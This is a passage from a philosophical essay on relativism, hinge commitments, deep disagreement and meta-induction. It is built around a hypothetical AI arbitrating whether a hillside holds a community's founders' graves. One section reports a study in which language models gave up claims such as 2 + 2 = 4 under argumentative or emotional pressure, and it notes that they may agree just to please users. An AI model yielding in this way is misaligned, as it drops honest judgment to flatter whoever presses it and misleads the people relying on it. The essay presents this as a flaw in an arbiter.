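A rival that does pass the test raises a further problem. Vanrie and Van Dyck note that Boghossian later conceded that a legitimate doubt about our whole system would probably leave us in a "crippling skepticism". He does not explain how we could recover from it. The AI would face this problem only if it doubted all its norms at once. The ten settlements would raise a doubt about how it treats recitation, which it could investigate with the norms it still trusted.

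### Why "no neutral defence" does not mean "equally correct"

Even if the relativist is right up to step 5, and neither the operators nor the elders can show that their norms are more correct without relying on those norms, step 7 doesn't follow without step 6. Two witnesses to an accident may disagree about whether the traffic light was green, and if there was no camera, neither may be able to prove the other wrong. One may still be more reliable, because they had a clear view while the other was looking into the sun.

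The same holds for norms insofar as their correctness depends on whether they lead to the truth. Suppose radar and trenches would give the right answer on 95 of 100 slopes, and recitation on 60. That difference would exist even if nobody had counted, or if somebody had and the keepers rejected the result. Kusch's relativist reply to this sort of argument is that whether a norm tracks the truth depends on what we mean by "truth" and "tracking". What we mean may be a good question to ask about religious experience, but on the hillside both sides mean the same thing when they say there is a body in the ground.

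Boghossian accepts something like step 6 because he sees little point in absolute facts about justification that nobody could ever know, though he allows that a person might be unable to know them at a particular moment, for example after meeting an impressive rival. MacFarlane observes that the argument would not persuade anyone who accepts, as reliabilists do, that justification can depend on facts we can't discover by reflection. The elders could take a reliabilist view of recitation as easily as the operators could of radar, but at most one of the two methods is right about this slope.

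MacFarlane thinks a milder relativism is easier to defend. According to subjective Bayesianism, everyone should revise their degrees of confidence by the same rule when they get new evidence, but no rule fixes where they should start. So what a person is justified in believing after seeing the evidence depends partly on where they began. Bellarmine started out very confident in a literal reading of the Bible, so he needed stronger evidence than Galileo did to give it up.

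Suppose the empty trenches are 20 times as likely if the slope has no graves as if it has them. A council member who began at 50% should now put the chance of graves at about 5%, while an elder who began at 99.9% should still put it at about 98%. Both have followed the rule correctly. Two more independent surveys of the same strength would lower the elder's estimate to about 71% and then 11%. But an elder who believes that God hides the graves from diggers expects empty trenches either way, so will stay at 99.9% however many surveys there are.

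In this sense the council member and the first elder can be equally justified, given their starting points, but one is closer to the truth, because either there are graves or there are not. Even this relativism includes an absolute norm, since the rule for revising confidence is the same for everyone. It explains how reasonable people can disagree after seeing the same trenches, but it gives no one a reason to treat 5% and 98% as equally good estimates for planning a road.

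### A sceptical argument that stops halfway

The relativist's argument closely resembles the ancient problem of the criterion. In *Scepticism, relativism and the argument from the criterion*, Sankey (2012) argues that this is no coincidence and calls relativism "ultimately a sceptical doctrine". The Greek sceptics found no satisfactory defence of any norm, so they suspended judgment. Relativists agree that norms lack such a defence, but say that people's beliefs are still justified by whichever norms their community uses.

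This last move is hard to defend. If no norm has any justification, then all norms are equally justified only in the sense that none is justified at all. It is unclear how an unjustified norm could justify a belief. A relativist who thinks it can has accepted that norms can justify beliefs without being justified themselves, and the sceptical argument then loses its force against the absolutist too. *The Pyrrhonian Argument for Epistemic Relativism* (Carter, 2016) also concludes that this route to relativism "falls flat" despite its initial promise.

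Sankey's comparison also implies that the sceptic's question applies to a norm that everyone shares. If the AI and the elders agreed on a neutral standard, the sceptic could still ask what justified it. So the disagreement on the hillside, which seemed to make relativism attractive, adds nothing to this version of the argument. If the argument worked, it would also work in a world where everybody had the same norms, and there it would look like scepticism.

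Sankey's own answer borrows from Roderick Chisholm, who began with particular things that people know rather than a general criterion of knowledge. We know where the bodies are in a mapped cemetery, so we can check which norms lead to the right graves there. Some will turn out to be more reliable than others, and relativists would then be wrong to treat all norms as equal. Kusch objects that people always test such things against the background of some epistemic system. That is true, but some tests can still be useful. The community accepts the cemetery map, so it has no grounds to object to a test that uses it. Harvey Siegel similarly argues, and Sankey agrees, that people need a standard that is neutral between them to settle a particular dispute, not one that is neutral between all possible systems. The cemetery test would still leave open whether the founders' graves are like other graves.

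### Whether relativism is stable

Boghossian's third reply is that relativists cannot state their view without undermining it. Take the judgment "The recitation does not justify believing in the graves." Under relativism as Boghossian formulates it, this can be true only if it means "According to the system I accept, the recitation does not justify believing in the graves." But the longer sentence only describes a system, so it no longer criticizes the belief as the original judgment did. An elder could agree with it and see no reason to change his or her mind, just as someone playing draughts can agree that a move is illegal in chess.

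Boghossian finds a similar problem with the norms themselves. Observation and Induction are general versions of judgments about what justifies what. If such judgments are false without the qualifier "according to my system", then the norms are false too, and the relativist is recommending a system of falsehoods.

Kusch answers that absolutists also judge from within a system, and nobody expects them to mention it in every sentence. A speaker may need a community and its training to make a judgment that isn't about that community. Crispin Wright suggested that the relativist could instead leave the sentence as it is and let its truth depend on the standards of whoever assesses it. Wright thought this failed too, because the norms would be true only relative to further norms, without end. Kusch accepts the regress and finds it harmless. He thinks it reflects the fact that every community inherited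 its norms from earlier ones.

The essay *Does Rorty's Pragmatism Undermine* offers a different repair. Norms specify what people are justified in believing for a purpose, and communities differ in their purposes. Trusting one's eyes is useful for predicting and controlling the environment. Trusting scripture might have been useful for preserving the Church and the culture of Europe, which Rorty took to be among Bellarmine's concerns. This version avoids Boghossian's objection, but it supports relativism less than it seems to. Both sides on the hillside want to avoid driving a road through the founders' bodies. Once they share that purpose, which norms serve it best is a factual question with the same answer for everyone.

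Boghossian has therefore not refuted every form of relativism. He also attacks a claim that many relativists reject. According to Kusch, Barnes and Bloor have denied since 1982 that all beliefs are equally true. They hold that historians and sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. Rorty said that nobody believes every view is as good as every other, and endorsed Galileo's position on the ground that we are his heirs. These writers all claim that no neutral ranking of systems is possible. A person can accept that claim and still rely on their own system without apology.

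### What relativism would mean for the AI's verdict

A relativist AI would report that, by empiricist standards, the evidence supports the conclusion that the slope has no graves, and that by the community's standards it may not. It would not report that there are no graves "for the council" but that there are graves "for the community". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that relativists still treat judgments about justification as true or false, but only relatively. Both of the AI's judgments about the evidence could therefore be true, and the elders could accept both.

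This would be useful for the council to know, because it would show exactly where the parties disagree. But the council still has to decide where to put the road, and the report doesn't specify which standards to use. If the council asks the AI for a single finding, the AI has to apply some set of norms, and applying its own is consistent with relativism.

Even if no system is absolutely correct, it doesn't follow that the AI must defer to Tradition about the founders. The community's system wouldn't be absolutely correct either, and the lack of a ranking is no reason to put Tradition first. The claim that outsiders must defer also depends on a norm. If that norm holds for everyone, then some norms are absolute, contrary to relativism. If it holds only within the community's system, the AI has no reason to follow it. The community may have good moral or political grounds for asking the council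 to stay off the slope, such as respect for the dead or a minority's right to protect its sacred places, but those grounds don't depend on relativism.

Relativism appeals to people partly because it seems to protect those with little power from being told that they are wrong. Boghossian's example is the Lakota, some of whom say that their ancestors came from inside the earth, while archaeologists say that they came across the Bering Strait. In a passage that MacFarlane quotes, Boghossian warns that relativism would protect the powerful too, because if they can't criticise the oppressed, then "the oppressed can't criticise the powerful" either. Under relativism, the hillside community could still object that the surveyors had broken their own rules, for example by ignoring the acidity of the soil, but it could no longer say that the council was simply wrong to give its recitation so little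 weight.

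## Hinge commitments and disagreements about them

According to the sceptical argument that relativists borrow, a justification fails if it runs in a circle, continues without end, or stops at an undefended assumption. Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned the last of these claims in notes he wrote between 1949 and his death in 1951, published in 1969 as *On Certainty*. He thought people can give reasons and raise doubts only if they are already certain of some things without reasons. Philosophers call such a certainty a hinge commitment, or a hinge, after his remark "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put."

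### Why doubt needs certainties

One of Wittgenstein's examples is a person's certainty that they have hands. Checking by looking is useful only if their eyes work, and people are normally no surer of their eyesight than of having hands. They would test their eyes by looking at familiar objects, and their hands would serve as well as any other. So looking adds nothing to their certainty. A patient who wakes up in hospital after a serious car accident, however, has a real question about their hands and can sensibly answer it by looking.

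Another example is that the Earth has existed for a very long time. Fossils and old documents are evidence about the distant past only if the Earth did not come into existence a few minutes ago with them already in place. As Coliva (2025) argues in *Deep disagreements and the genealogical challenge*, such evidence presupposes that the Earth is old and therefore can't independently support that claim. Most people never learned that the Earth is old as a separate fact. A child who hears that someone climbed a mountain many years ago also learns from the story that the mountain existed then.

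The surveyors on the hillside rely on this hinge when they treat undisturbed soil as a sign that nobody has dug there. The elders rely on it too, because founders could not have been buried if there had been no past.

Wittgenstein held that doubt itself depends on hinges, so they are not just assumptions people settle for because they lack the time to check everything. A doubt makes sense only if something could count for or against it. Someone who doubted their eyesight, their memory, the meanings of their words and the existence of the past all at once would have nothing left that could support the doubt or remove it. This explains why inquiry needs hinges, but it doesn't show that people's hinges are true.

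### Three accounts of hinges

Philosophers who build on *On Certainty* disagree about whether it is rational to hold a hinge. Crispin Wright thinks people have a warrant for their hinges that doesn't come from evidence. In a 2004 paper, quoted in Coliva's *In Quest of a Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology* (2020), he says people are entitled to trust the presuppositions of an inquiry without specific evidence for them if two conditions are met. The inquiry must be indispensable, or at least valuable enough to us, and any attempt to defend its presuppositions must lead to further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

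Coliva objects that this gives people only a practical reason. A hiker with one way off a mountain has good reason to trust the rope bridge, but that doesn't make the bridge any stronger. Wright concedes that an entitlement is not evidence that the presupposition is likely to be true. The elders might also meet his conditions, since their religious life is valuable to them and any defence of their scripture would probably rely on presuppositions no more secure than the scripture.

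Annalisa Coliva compares hinges to the rules of a game. Kicking a ball between two posts counts as a goal only because of the rules of football, which are part of the game even though they are not moves in it. Similarly, a visual experience of a cup counts as evidence of a cup only for someone who takes it for granted that there are physical objects and that the senses can reveal them. Coliva therefore considers it rational to hold a proposition if evidence justifies it, or if it cannot itself be justified but assuming it makes justification possible. On her view, sceptics are wrong to call hinges irrational merely because they lack evidence.

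The philosopher G. E. Moore offered his own hands as proof of an external world. In Coliva's view, the proof can't justify its conclusion, because Moore had to assume an external world before his experience could count as evidence of a hand. A person can therefore know that there is a hand in front of them, and that this entails an external world, without knowing that there is an external world. Coliva accepts this odd-sounding consequence for a small number of very general hinges.

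Duncan Pritchard holds that hinges are outside rational assessment, and so neither rational nor irrational. Pritchard (2021), in *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, argues that all of a person's hinges express one underlying conviction, that they are not radically and fundamentally mistaken. Which particular certainties express it depends on what else the person believes. Pritchard is certain of never having been to the Moon, but only fairly certain of never having been to Norwich, because the family might have passed through it on a childhood holiday. In an age of routine space travel, people might be only fairly certain that they had never been to the Moon. When someone realises that they have no reason to think they have hands, they don't start to doubt it, and they act as before.

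Suppose an elder asks the surveyors why they trust their eyes. Wright would say they are entitled to, because they can't do without eyesight and any defence of it would be no more secure. Coliva would say that trusting the senses is part of what it is to have evidence about physical things. Pritchard would say that the surveyors have no reason and don't need one. But the elder trusts eyesight too, so none of these answers addresses their dispute, which is about whether an empty trench means there is no grave. The surveyors' claim that it does is not a hinge on any of the three accounts, because they believe it on the basis of earlier digs and acidic soil could give them a reason to withdraw it.

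### Deep disagreement and common ground

The term "deep disagreement" comes from Robert Fogelin's 1985 paper *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*. According to Vinten (2025), in *Wittgenstein, Religion and Deep Epistemic Injustice*, Fogelin holds that everyday arguments take place against a background of shared beliefs and preferences. A disagreement is deep if the parties lack part of that background because they hold different "framework propositions" or rules. A dispute can be important without being deep. Coliva gives the example of siblings who disagree about whether one of them should inherit $200,000 or $100,000. A lot of money is at stake, but they presumably all accept some way of finding out, such as reading the will.

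Fogelin thought that deep disagreements, by their nature, cannot be resolved rationally. Wittgenstein had written that "At the end of reasons comes persuasion" and had given missionaries converting people as an example. Pritchard is more hopeful that such disagreements can be resolved rationally.

1. Everyone's hinges express the same conviction, that they are not radically mistaken.
2. People can understand each other only if they agree about a great deal. If nearly everything a stranger said about trees seemed false to us, we would start to wonder whether the stranger meant trees.
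3. So people who understand each other share many beliefs and many hinges, even if they differ about some.
4. Attacking a hinge directly is usually fruitless. But a person's hinges depend on their other beliefs, and those can change for good reasons.
5. So by starting from what they share, each side can rationally change the other's hinges indirectly.

Pritchard calls this a "side-on" approach. On the hillside, the surveyors might, without attacking Tradition, show the elders cases from elsewhere in which two unbroken lines of keepers recited different burial places for the same person. Elders who accepted enough of these cases might gradually stop treating an unbroken line as beyond question. The elders could use the same approach by telling the surveyors about recitations that had led people to lost sites.

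Pritchard (2022), in *Quasi-fideism and epistemic relativism*, accepts a weak form of relativism, in which people can have different but equally legitimate epistemic systems. Pritchard rejects the stronger claim that people with different systems can't resolve their deep disagreements rationally even in principle.

In *Against Quasi-Fideism* (2025), Coliva doubts that shared hinges could settle such a disagreement without begging the question against one side. The parties on the hillside agree that the Earth is old, that they have hands and that other people exist, but this doesn't settle whether there are graves on the slope. For that, they would need to agree on how to weigh a recitation against an empty trench, and they don't.

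This objection doesn't refute Pritchard's conclusion, but it makes it less useful. People who share many beliefs may be able to reason towards agreement, but they may not share the beliefs that matter for their dispute. Pritchard grants that resolving a deep disagreement may be impossible in practice, and that hinges change slowly. The elders' certainty might take a generation to shift, which is too long for the council to wait before deciding where to put the road.

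### Whether religion and ordinary belief are on a par

Alston's parity argument compared experience of God with the senses as sources of belief, while Pritchard compares the hinges behind religious and ordinary belief. Fideism is the view that faith neither has nor needs rational support. Pritchard calls his position quasi-fideism because he limits this claim to a believer's most basic convictions and makes the same claim about everyone else's most basic convictions.

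The idea goes back to John Henry Newman, whose *Grammar of Assent* (1870) influenced *On Certainty*. On this view, a believer's basic convictions, such as that God exists, are hinges. They have no rational support, but neither do other people's hinges, so this is not a fault peculiar to religion. The believer's other religious beliefs are ordinary beliefs, and we can assess whether they are rational given the hinges. Pritchard now prefers "God loves me" as the example, because "God exists" seems too abstract for such a visceral certainty.

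Quasi-fideism may protect fewer of the community's beliefs than its members would like. They may hold the existence of God as a hinge. But their belief that the founders lie in this particular slope rests on the scripture and the keepers' testimony, so it seems to be one of the beliefs that Pritchard leaves open to assessment.

Coliva argues that the parity fails, because losing a religious hinge has different consequences from losing an ordinary one. If people could no longer be certain that they had hands, they could no longer trust their eyes about anything else. A Christian who loses faith may lose hope, or the expectation of seeing loved ones again, but can still find out ordinary facts, such as where the car keys are. So belief in God isn't a condition of having evidence about the world. It also differs from the certainty that the Earth is round, which people have stopped checking because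 the evidence is overwhelming. Coliva concludes that religious hinges lack both features that make other hinges rational, and that quasi-fideism therefore leaves them resting on faith alone.

Moyal-Sharrock (2025), in *The 'Local' Nature of Religious Hinges and the Problem of 'Honest Doubt'*, replies that Coliva is comparing religious hinges with the wrong ones. Universal hinges, such as "There exist people other than myself", are certainties that no healthy person can give up. Local hinges belong to a particular community at a particular time. Examples include "The earth is flat", "The earth is round", "God exists" and "The Rain God makes it rain". Religious hinges are always local, so losing them would not destroy a person's ability to reason. In Moyal-Sharrock's view, the parity holds as long as we compare religious hinges only with other local hinges.

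This saves the argument by weakening it. An elder could say that God's existence is as certain to the community as the roundness of the Earth is to the surveyors, since both groups absorbed their certainty as children and build on it every day. But if someone challenged the surveyors, they could produce satellite photographs. Moyal-Sharrock answers that evidence explains where such a certainty came from, not why people now treat it as beyond doubt. That may be true, but the two certainties are then alike in how people use them and not in how well evidence supports them, which an arbiter has to consider.

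Local hinges can also be gained and lost over time. In an example Moyal-Sharrock takes from the philosopher Neil O'Hara, the early Israelites avoided pork to keep apart from Canaanite religious practice. By the Second Temple period, the ban had become an absolute law that no longer depended on its original purpose. Many Jews today treat it as open to question, while for others it is still a hinge. On the hillside, the belief about where the founders are buried could have a similar history. It may have begun as information the first keeper passed on, and then become a certainty that some members can't question without leaving the community. Others may regard it as an ordinary belief. Quasi-fideism would then protect it only for the members who hold it as a hinge.

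Moyal-Sharrock also thinks that people give up local hinges through a kind of erosion rather than by reasoning. If so, the surveyors' side-on approach might well change the elders' minds, but not by giving them reasons to drop the hinge, and Pritchard needs the change to be rational.

### Can upbringing discredit a hinge?

John Stuart Mill remarked in 1859 that the same causes that made someone a churchman in London would have made them a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. People often put the complaint more bluntly: "You just believe that because you were brought up to believe it." This complaint looks especially damaging to hinges, since people typically acquire them through their upbringing.

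Coliva thinks that acquiring a belief through upbringing doesn't by itself discredit it. Many people don't know the medical evidence that smoking causes cancer and believe it only because others told them. Their belief is still rational because they defer to experts who do know the evidence. Whether a hinge's origin in upbringing counts against it depends on the kind of hinge.

Coliva calls "There are physical objects" a de jure hinge, because people can't have evidence about the world around them without assuming it. It is rational to hold this hinge, however a person acquired it. De facto hinges are empirical claims that people have stopped testing. Wittgenstein was certain in 1950 that nobody had been to the Moon. That was reasonable then, but the 1969 landing would have given him good reason to change his mind. Nurtured hinges, such as "God exists", come from upbringing and often mark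 who belongs to a community. The reasons for them either depend on already accepting them or are no stronger than the reasons against them, and more evidence of the same kind would not change that. Coliva argues that people who realise this do not hold such a hinge rationally.

The criticism applies to unbelievers too, since an atheist who accepts only scientific causes begs the question against the believer. Coliva also doesn't think that agnosticism is the only rational position. A mathematician who suspends judgment about an unproved theorem knows that a proof would settle it, but an agnostic has no comparable idea of what would settle whether God exists.

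The claim about the graves seems closer to a de facto hinge. Wittgenstein wrote that intelligent people accept the biblical story of creation while others regard it as proven false, and he seemed unsure whether there was an objective way to decide between them. Coliva thinks he chose a bad example, because the age of the Earth is an empirical matter and the evidence is overwhelming. Whether there are bodies in a slope is an empirical matter too, so people could criticize the elders' certainty using evidence from the trenches.

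But the elders may not accept this classification. Anyone who treats the question of the graves as purely empirical has already decided that digging is the right way to answer it. Coliva notes that, on one reading of Wittgenstein, people with a different picture of the world would at some point have to accept that science gives stronger reasons than an oracle or the Bible about matters like geology. If the AI dismissed the idea that God hides the graves from diggers merely because it recognises only natural causes, it would be relying on something very like its own nurtured hinge.

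### What would be a hinge in an AI

*Wittgenstein and ML*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, looks for an AI's hinges in the design of its neural network. It describes two networks that predict from photographs whether two children are siblings. If Ann is Ben's sibling, Ben is Ann's, so the order of the photographs should not affect the answer. Each network calculates a score xᵀAy, where x and y are the photographs written as lists of numbers and A is a table of numbers. If A is symmetric, xᵀAy = yᵀAx, so swapping the photographs leaves the score the same. One network has to learn a roughly symmetric table from examples. The designers built the other so that its score is symmetric whatever it learns, and the post compares this built-in symmetry to a hinge.

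This comparison doesn't help much with a language model, because the model learns from its training texts both that the Earth is old and how archaeologists reason. The model's design settles very little about what counts as evidence. Coliva also holds that a commitment is a hinge because of its role in inquiry. A rule learned in training could play that role if the model used it to judge other claims and never tested it.

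Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models hold on to any claims in this way. They challenged models available in October 2025, and successors available in February 2026, on five claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat. They appealed to friendship and trust, or argued that a model can't know anything because it only reflects its training, but offered no evidence against the claims themselves. Every model gave up or suspended some claim in at least one conversation. Some newer models held out longer and resisted the appeals to friendship, but still gave way to the arguments about knowledge.

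People who can't answer a sceptic usually go on believing that 2 + 2 = 4, whereas the models tended to keep their position while they had a rebuttal and abandon it when they had none left. But Sokol and colleagues did not test people in the same conversations, and a model may say that the Earth is flat just to agree with the user. Developers have also released stronger models since. Still, an arbiter that behaved like this would be a poor one, because either party could get it to abandon its standards by arguing for long enough.

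Rules that developers deliberately give a model are better candidates for hinges. Loi's proposed rules for judging sources would apply to how an AI weighs evidence, whether or not it has beliefs. Sokol and colleagues allow that a commitment instilled late in training could be as central as one that emerged earlier. If an AI's guidelines ranked excavation above recitation, the AI would apply that ranking in every dispute about graves, and no finding in any one dispute would count against it. The ranking would work like a hinge for the AI, even though the developers had reasons for choosing it and could later change it.

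### Whether a chosen hinge earns the same tolerance

There seems to be no published work on whether a hinge commitment that an AI's developers chose deserves the tolerance that philosophers extend to people's hinge commitments. The discussion below is an inference from those philosophers' accounts of people.

Pritchard excuses people for having unsupported hinges partly because they have no choice. In his account, people can't treat a hinge as a hypothesis. But developers treat a ranking of sources as a hypothesis when they compare it with alternatives, test it and revise it, so they can't use Pritchard's excuse for it.

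Wright's entitlement doesn't obviously cover the ranking either. It applies to a commitment when any defence of it would rest on presuppositions that are no more secure than the commitment itself. The developers can test the ranking by comparing recitations with excavations at cemeteries that both sides accept as correctly mapped. This test relies on eyesight and induction, but both sides are surer of those than of the ranking.

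Coliva's account puts the developers in a better position, because the standing of a de jure hinge doesn't depend on where it came from. If they build in the assumption that there are physical objects, the fact that they chose it does no harm, since the elders also need that assumption for everyday tasks such as crossing a street. But the developers have to support a ranking of excavation above recitation as they would any empirical claim, because people can have evidence without accepting that ranking. If the developers can't support it, the ranking is no better than a nurtured hinge.

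The fact that a company wrote a rule is not enough reason to dismiss it, since parents and teachers also choose much of what children come to take for granted, and people don't usually think less of the children's certainties for that. But people tolerate one another's hinges partly out of consideration for what others would lose by giving them up. Coliva describes the loss of faith as an "existential blow", and an elder who gave up the burial place might also lose friends and a way of life, whereas developers who change a ranking lose some work.

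Their choice also affects many more people, because the same ranking would apply in every dispute the AI handled. People might not think to question that ranking. Coliva (2026), in *Hinges and AI*, argues that people's trust in AI resembles their trust in hinges, and distinguishes this trust from whether the AI is trustworthy.

The same reasoning applies if the community builds its own AI and makes the truth of its scripture a fixed starting point. Members could reasonably use it to explore what their tradition implies, but they could not expect the council to treat the AI's certainty about the graves as further evidence, because they built that certainty into it.

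The council's developers therefore don't owe the community a defence of the assumption that the hillside still exists when nobody is looking at it. But if their AI gives an unbroken recitation almost no weight against an empty trench, they owe the community a defence of that weighting, which must include how often recitations and excavations have turned out to be right.

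## Judging every method by its record of predictions

Developers who rank excavation above recitation should show the community how often each has been right. But past success supports the ranking only if methods that did well before will go on doing well, which is an inductive assumption. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz claims to justify relying on past success without circular reasoning. He proposes meta-induction, which weights all available prediction methods by their past success and predicts with the weighted mix. Prophecy and clairvoyance are weighted in the same way as science. A mathematical proof shows that, given enough predictions, the mix will do almost as well as the best available method, whichever that turns out to be. This defence of scientific standards has as strong a claim as any to be free of circularity.

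### The best available method, reliable or not

David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that defending induction by its past success is circular. Wesley Salmon added in 1957 that such a defence would equally justify counter-induction, the policy of expecting the opposite of what has happened so far. That policy has failed in the past, so by its own rule it should succeed next time.

Hans Reichenbach had already tried a less demanding justification of induction in 1938. He imagined a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could. Reichenbach argued that induction will find nature's regularities if there are any, and that no method will succeed if there are none. The second claim is wrong, because an oracle with foreknowledge could predict a completely irregular world. Reichenbach answered that someone using induction would notice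 the oracle's record and expect its success to continue. But Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that Reichenbach never worked out how a single rule could both generalise about events and keep track of other methods.

Schurz distinguishes two kinds of induction. Object-induction generalises about events, such as what surveyors find in trenches, while meta-induction assesses how well each method has predicted. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz, 2024), he claims that meta-induction is optimal, meaning that in the long run nobody could have done better by sticking to one of the available methods instead. He doesn't claim that it is reliable, which nobody can prove in advance because the world might be one in which every method fails.

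The proof needs only deduction and arithmetic. A sceptic could demand a defence of those too, but the elders already accept both.

### How the mix works

Suppose several methods forecast whether there are graves at a series of sites. Meta-induction proceeds in rounds, one for each site.

1. Each method gives a forecast between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a grave.
2. The meta-inductive forecast is the weighted average of these forecasts. All methods start with the same weight.
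3. The outcome becomes known, and counts as 1 if there is a grave and 0 if there is not. A method's loss is the distance between its forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 0.9 loses 0.1 if there is a grave and 0.9 if there is not.
4. Each method earns a score of 1 minus its loss, which goes towards its total score, S.
5. Each method's new weight is exp(η × S), divided by the sum of these values for all the methods so that the weights add up to 1.

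Here η = √(8 ln m/(n + 1)), where m is the number of methods, n is the number of rounds so far and ln is the natural logarithm. Each point of lead multiplies a method's relative weight by the same factor, because of the exponential function. That factor shrinks as the record grows, so a four-point lead raises a method's relative weight more after ten rounds than after a thousand.

Suppose we compare two methods, the surveyors' method and the keepers' recitation, and after ten sites the surveyors have 9 points and the keepers have 5. Then η is about 0.71, and the surveyors' weight is exp(0.71 × 4), or about 17, times the keepers'. This gives the surveyors about 94% of the total weight. If the surveyors now give the hillside a 5% chance of containing graves and the keepers give it 95%, the weighted average is about 10%. With the same four-point lead after 1,000 sites, the surveyors would get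 only about 57% of the weight.

Copying whichever method is ahead can fail if the lead keeps changing, because the copier may always switch to a method just before it fails. Sterkenburg describes an extreme case in which one method always says yes and the other always says no. A forecaster who has to choose between yes and no could be wrong in every round, although one of the two methods must be right at least half the time. If the forecaster may answer 0.5, it loses only half a point per round. Such hedging works in general only if the loss from an average forecast never exceeds the average of the separate losses, which is true when loss is measured by distance.

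By the theorem, with m methods, the average score of the mix after n rounds trails that of the best method by at most 1.77 × √(ln m/n). With two methods, this limit is about 0.147 after 100 rounds and 0.015 after 10,000. It holds for every possible sequence of events, even if some of the methods are designed to mislead the forecaster. The limit grows slowly as methods are added, and with 1,000 of them it is still only about 0.047 after 10,000 rounds. But with two methods it is 0.47 after ten rounds, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about a record as short as the one in the example.

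### From the theorem to trust in science

The theorem would apply equally in a world where astrologers predicted better than astronomers. To conclude that people should trust science, Schurz adds a premise about the actual record. He says in his 2019 book that in many fields some inductive method has been significantly more successful than every non-inductive one, and that the reverse has not been true in any field (quoted in Bakshi 2025, *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*). Bakshi notes that the book spends less than two of its 372 pages on this step.

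Sterkenburg argues that the premise has to be stronger. A method can have the best record and still get less weight than its rivals combined. Suppose science has 99 rivals and is two points ahead of each after ten rounds. The formula gives science about 28% of the weight, so if the rivals all make the same forecast, the mix will mostly reflect theirs. Science must therefore be far enough ahead that the mix's forecast is nearly the same as its own.

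Even then, Sterkenburg says, the argument justifies following science only for now, since a rival could start to do better tomorrow. Schurz accepts this but doesn't consider it a weakness, because the case for any scientific theory also depends on the evidence so far. He takes more seriously the complaint that the mix forecasts only the next event. He extends the method to events in the distant future, but concedes that laws meant to hold forever need support from further principles. The council is planning only one road, so justifying the next forecast would be enough.

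Leah Henderson rejects the second step. She argues that even if science and the mix now give nearly the same forecast, justifying one doesn't justify the other. If a coin toss happened to agree with careful scientific reasoning, nobody would think the toss was a justified way to reach the answer. Schurz (2023) agrees in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction* that the principle she attacks is too strong, but replies that a much weaker one is enough.

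The council could avoid this dispute by using the mix itself. But that would defend a procedure that also consults the keepers, whereas the operators wanted to defend the AI's empiricist standards. An AI that never considers the recitation's predictions can't use the theorem to justify its standards.

Bakshi raises two further problems. The first is how to identify induction. It predicts sunrises well and share prices badly, and anyone who counts only the fields where it does well makes its success true by definition. The second is that many methods have exactly the same record as induction so far but will make different predictions later.

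An elder's position can take this form. "Trust the surveyors everywhere except where the founders lie" has the same score as "trust the surveyors" on every site where no founder was supposed to be buried. If those are the only two methods, each gets half the weight. If one then forecasts a 5% chance of graves on the hillside and the other 95%, the combined forecast is 50%. Schurz proposes leaving out such methods because they are more complex. Bakshi objects that favouring simple methods is itself an inductive assumption about the world.

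Schurz also answers that a forecaster who tracks only the basic methods can keep up with any method that switches between them, if the switches are rare enough compared with the number of rounds. That helps over a long series, but the elder proposes a single switch, on the one slope that matters. The operators would do better to check how surveys turned out at other places people considered exceptional.

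### When the parties keep different records

The philosopher J. Brian Pitts is inclined to accept that meta-induction is optimal, but thinks the argument fails where people actually disagree. The forecaster in the theorem observes and remembers every outcome. Real people know most of the past through testimony, and they use the methods being judged to decide which testimony to believe. A historian who is confident that the dead stay dead will reject a report that a prophet raised someone. A believer may accept the report and count it as a success for the prophet. Each then has a record that supports the method used to compile it.

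Pitts shows that religious people have long reasoned from track records. Herodotus tells how King Croesus of Lydia tested several oracles before deciding whether to attack Persia. On the hundredth day after they left, his messengers asked each oracle what the king was doing. He was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze cauldron, which he thought nobody could guess, and Delphi got it right. In the Book of Numbers, God complains that the Israelites still don't believe him after all the signs he has given them. In both stories, past success is supposed to be a reason for trust. People who follow a prophet seldom think that the prophet has usually been wrong, so their record of the prophet's successes and failures differs from the sceptic's.

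Suppose the two methods gave the same answer at six of the ten sites and were right at five of those. At the other four, the recitation placed a grave and the surveyors said there was none. Quarrying has since destroyed all ten sites, so only reports remain. The excavators reported that the four disputed sites were empty, which gives the scores of 9 for the surveyors and 5 for the recitation. But according to the community's chronicle, villagers uncovered bones at each of the four.

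If the forecaster accepts the chronicle for one site, the scores become 8 and 6, and the surveyors' weight drops from 94% to 81%. Accepting it for two sites makes the methods tie. Accepting it for all four puts the keepers ahead by 9 to 5, gives them 94% of the weight, and raises the forecast chance of graves on the hillside from about 10% to about 90%. The formula is the same throughout, so the community could accept the whole proof and use it to defend recitation.

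### Shared observation and independent witnesses

Schurz replies that he rejects clairvoyance because of its poor record, not because he assumes that induction works. This answer depends on a fair way to compile the record, for which he sets two main conditions. People must describe the outcome in shared observational terms that a speaker can teach by pointing, such as "bone" or "dark soil". The record must also come from several independent observers, as many as possible.

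Independence matters for witnesses, as it did for the five AI models that all found no graves. Ten people repeating the same rumour provide no more evidence than one person. Schurz thinks miracle stories usually lack this independence, because later writers reworked earlier accounts. He says he knows of no miracle or fulfilled prophecy that comes close to meeting his conditions.

Hume's rule is to weigh a reported miracle against the chance that the witness is wrong. If the rule is read in terms of probability, it makes miracles hard to establish but not impossible, so it may not offer a quicker way to correct the record. Suppose a miracle of some kind has a one in a million chance of having happened, and a witness is 99 times as likely to report it if it happened as if it did not. After one report, its probability is only about one in 10,000. After three independent reports it is about 49%,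 and after four about 99%.

The figure of one in a million comes from induction over earlier cases. In 1916 the philosopher C. D. Broad noticed that this reliance on induction is in tension with Hume's own doubts about it, and Pitts uses the point against Schurz. A forecaster who removes miracles from the record because induction makes them improbable can't then use that record to test induction.

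Hume also argued that the miracles of rival religions discredit one another, and Schurz repeats the argument as a reason to distrust such reports in general. The argument has some force against a miracle that is supposed to prove a whole religion true. But two prophets with incompatible theologies could both correctly predict a drought, and the keepers could be right about a grave whether or not their beliefs about God are true.

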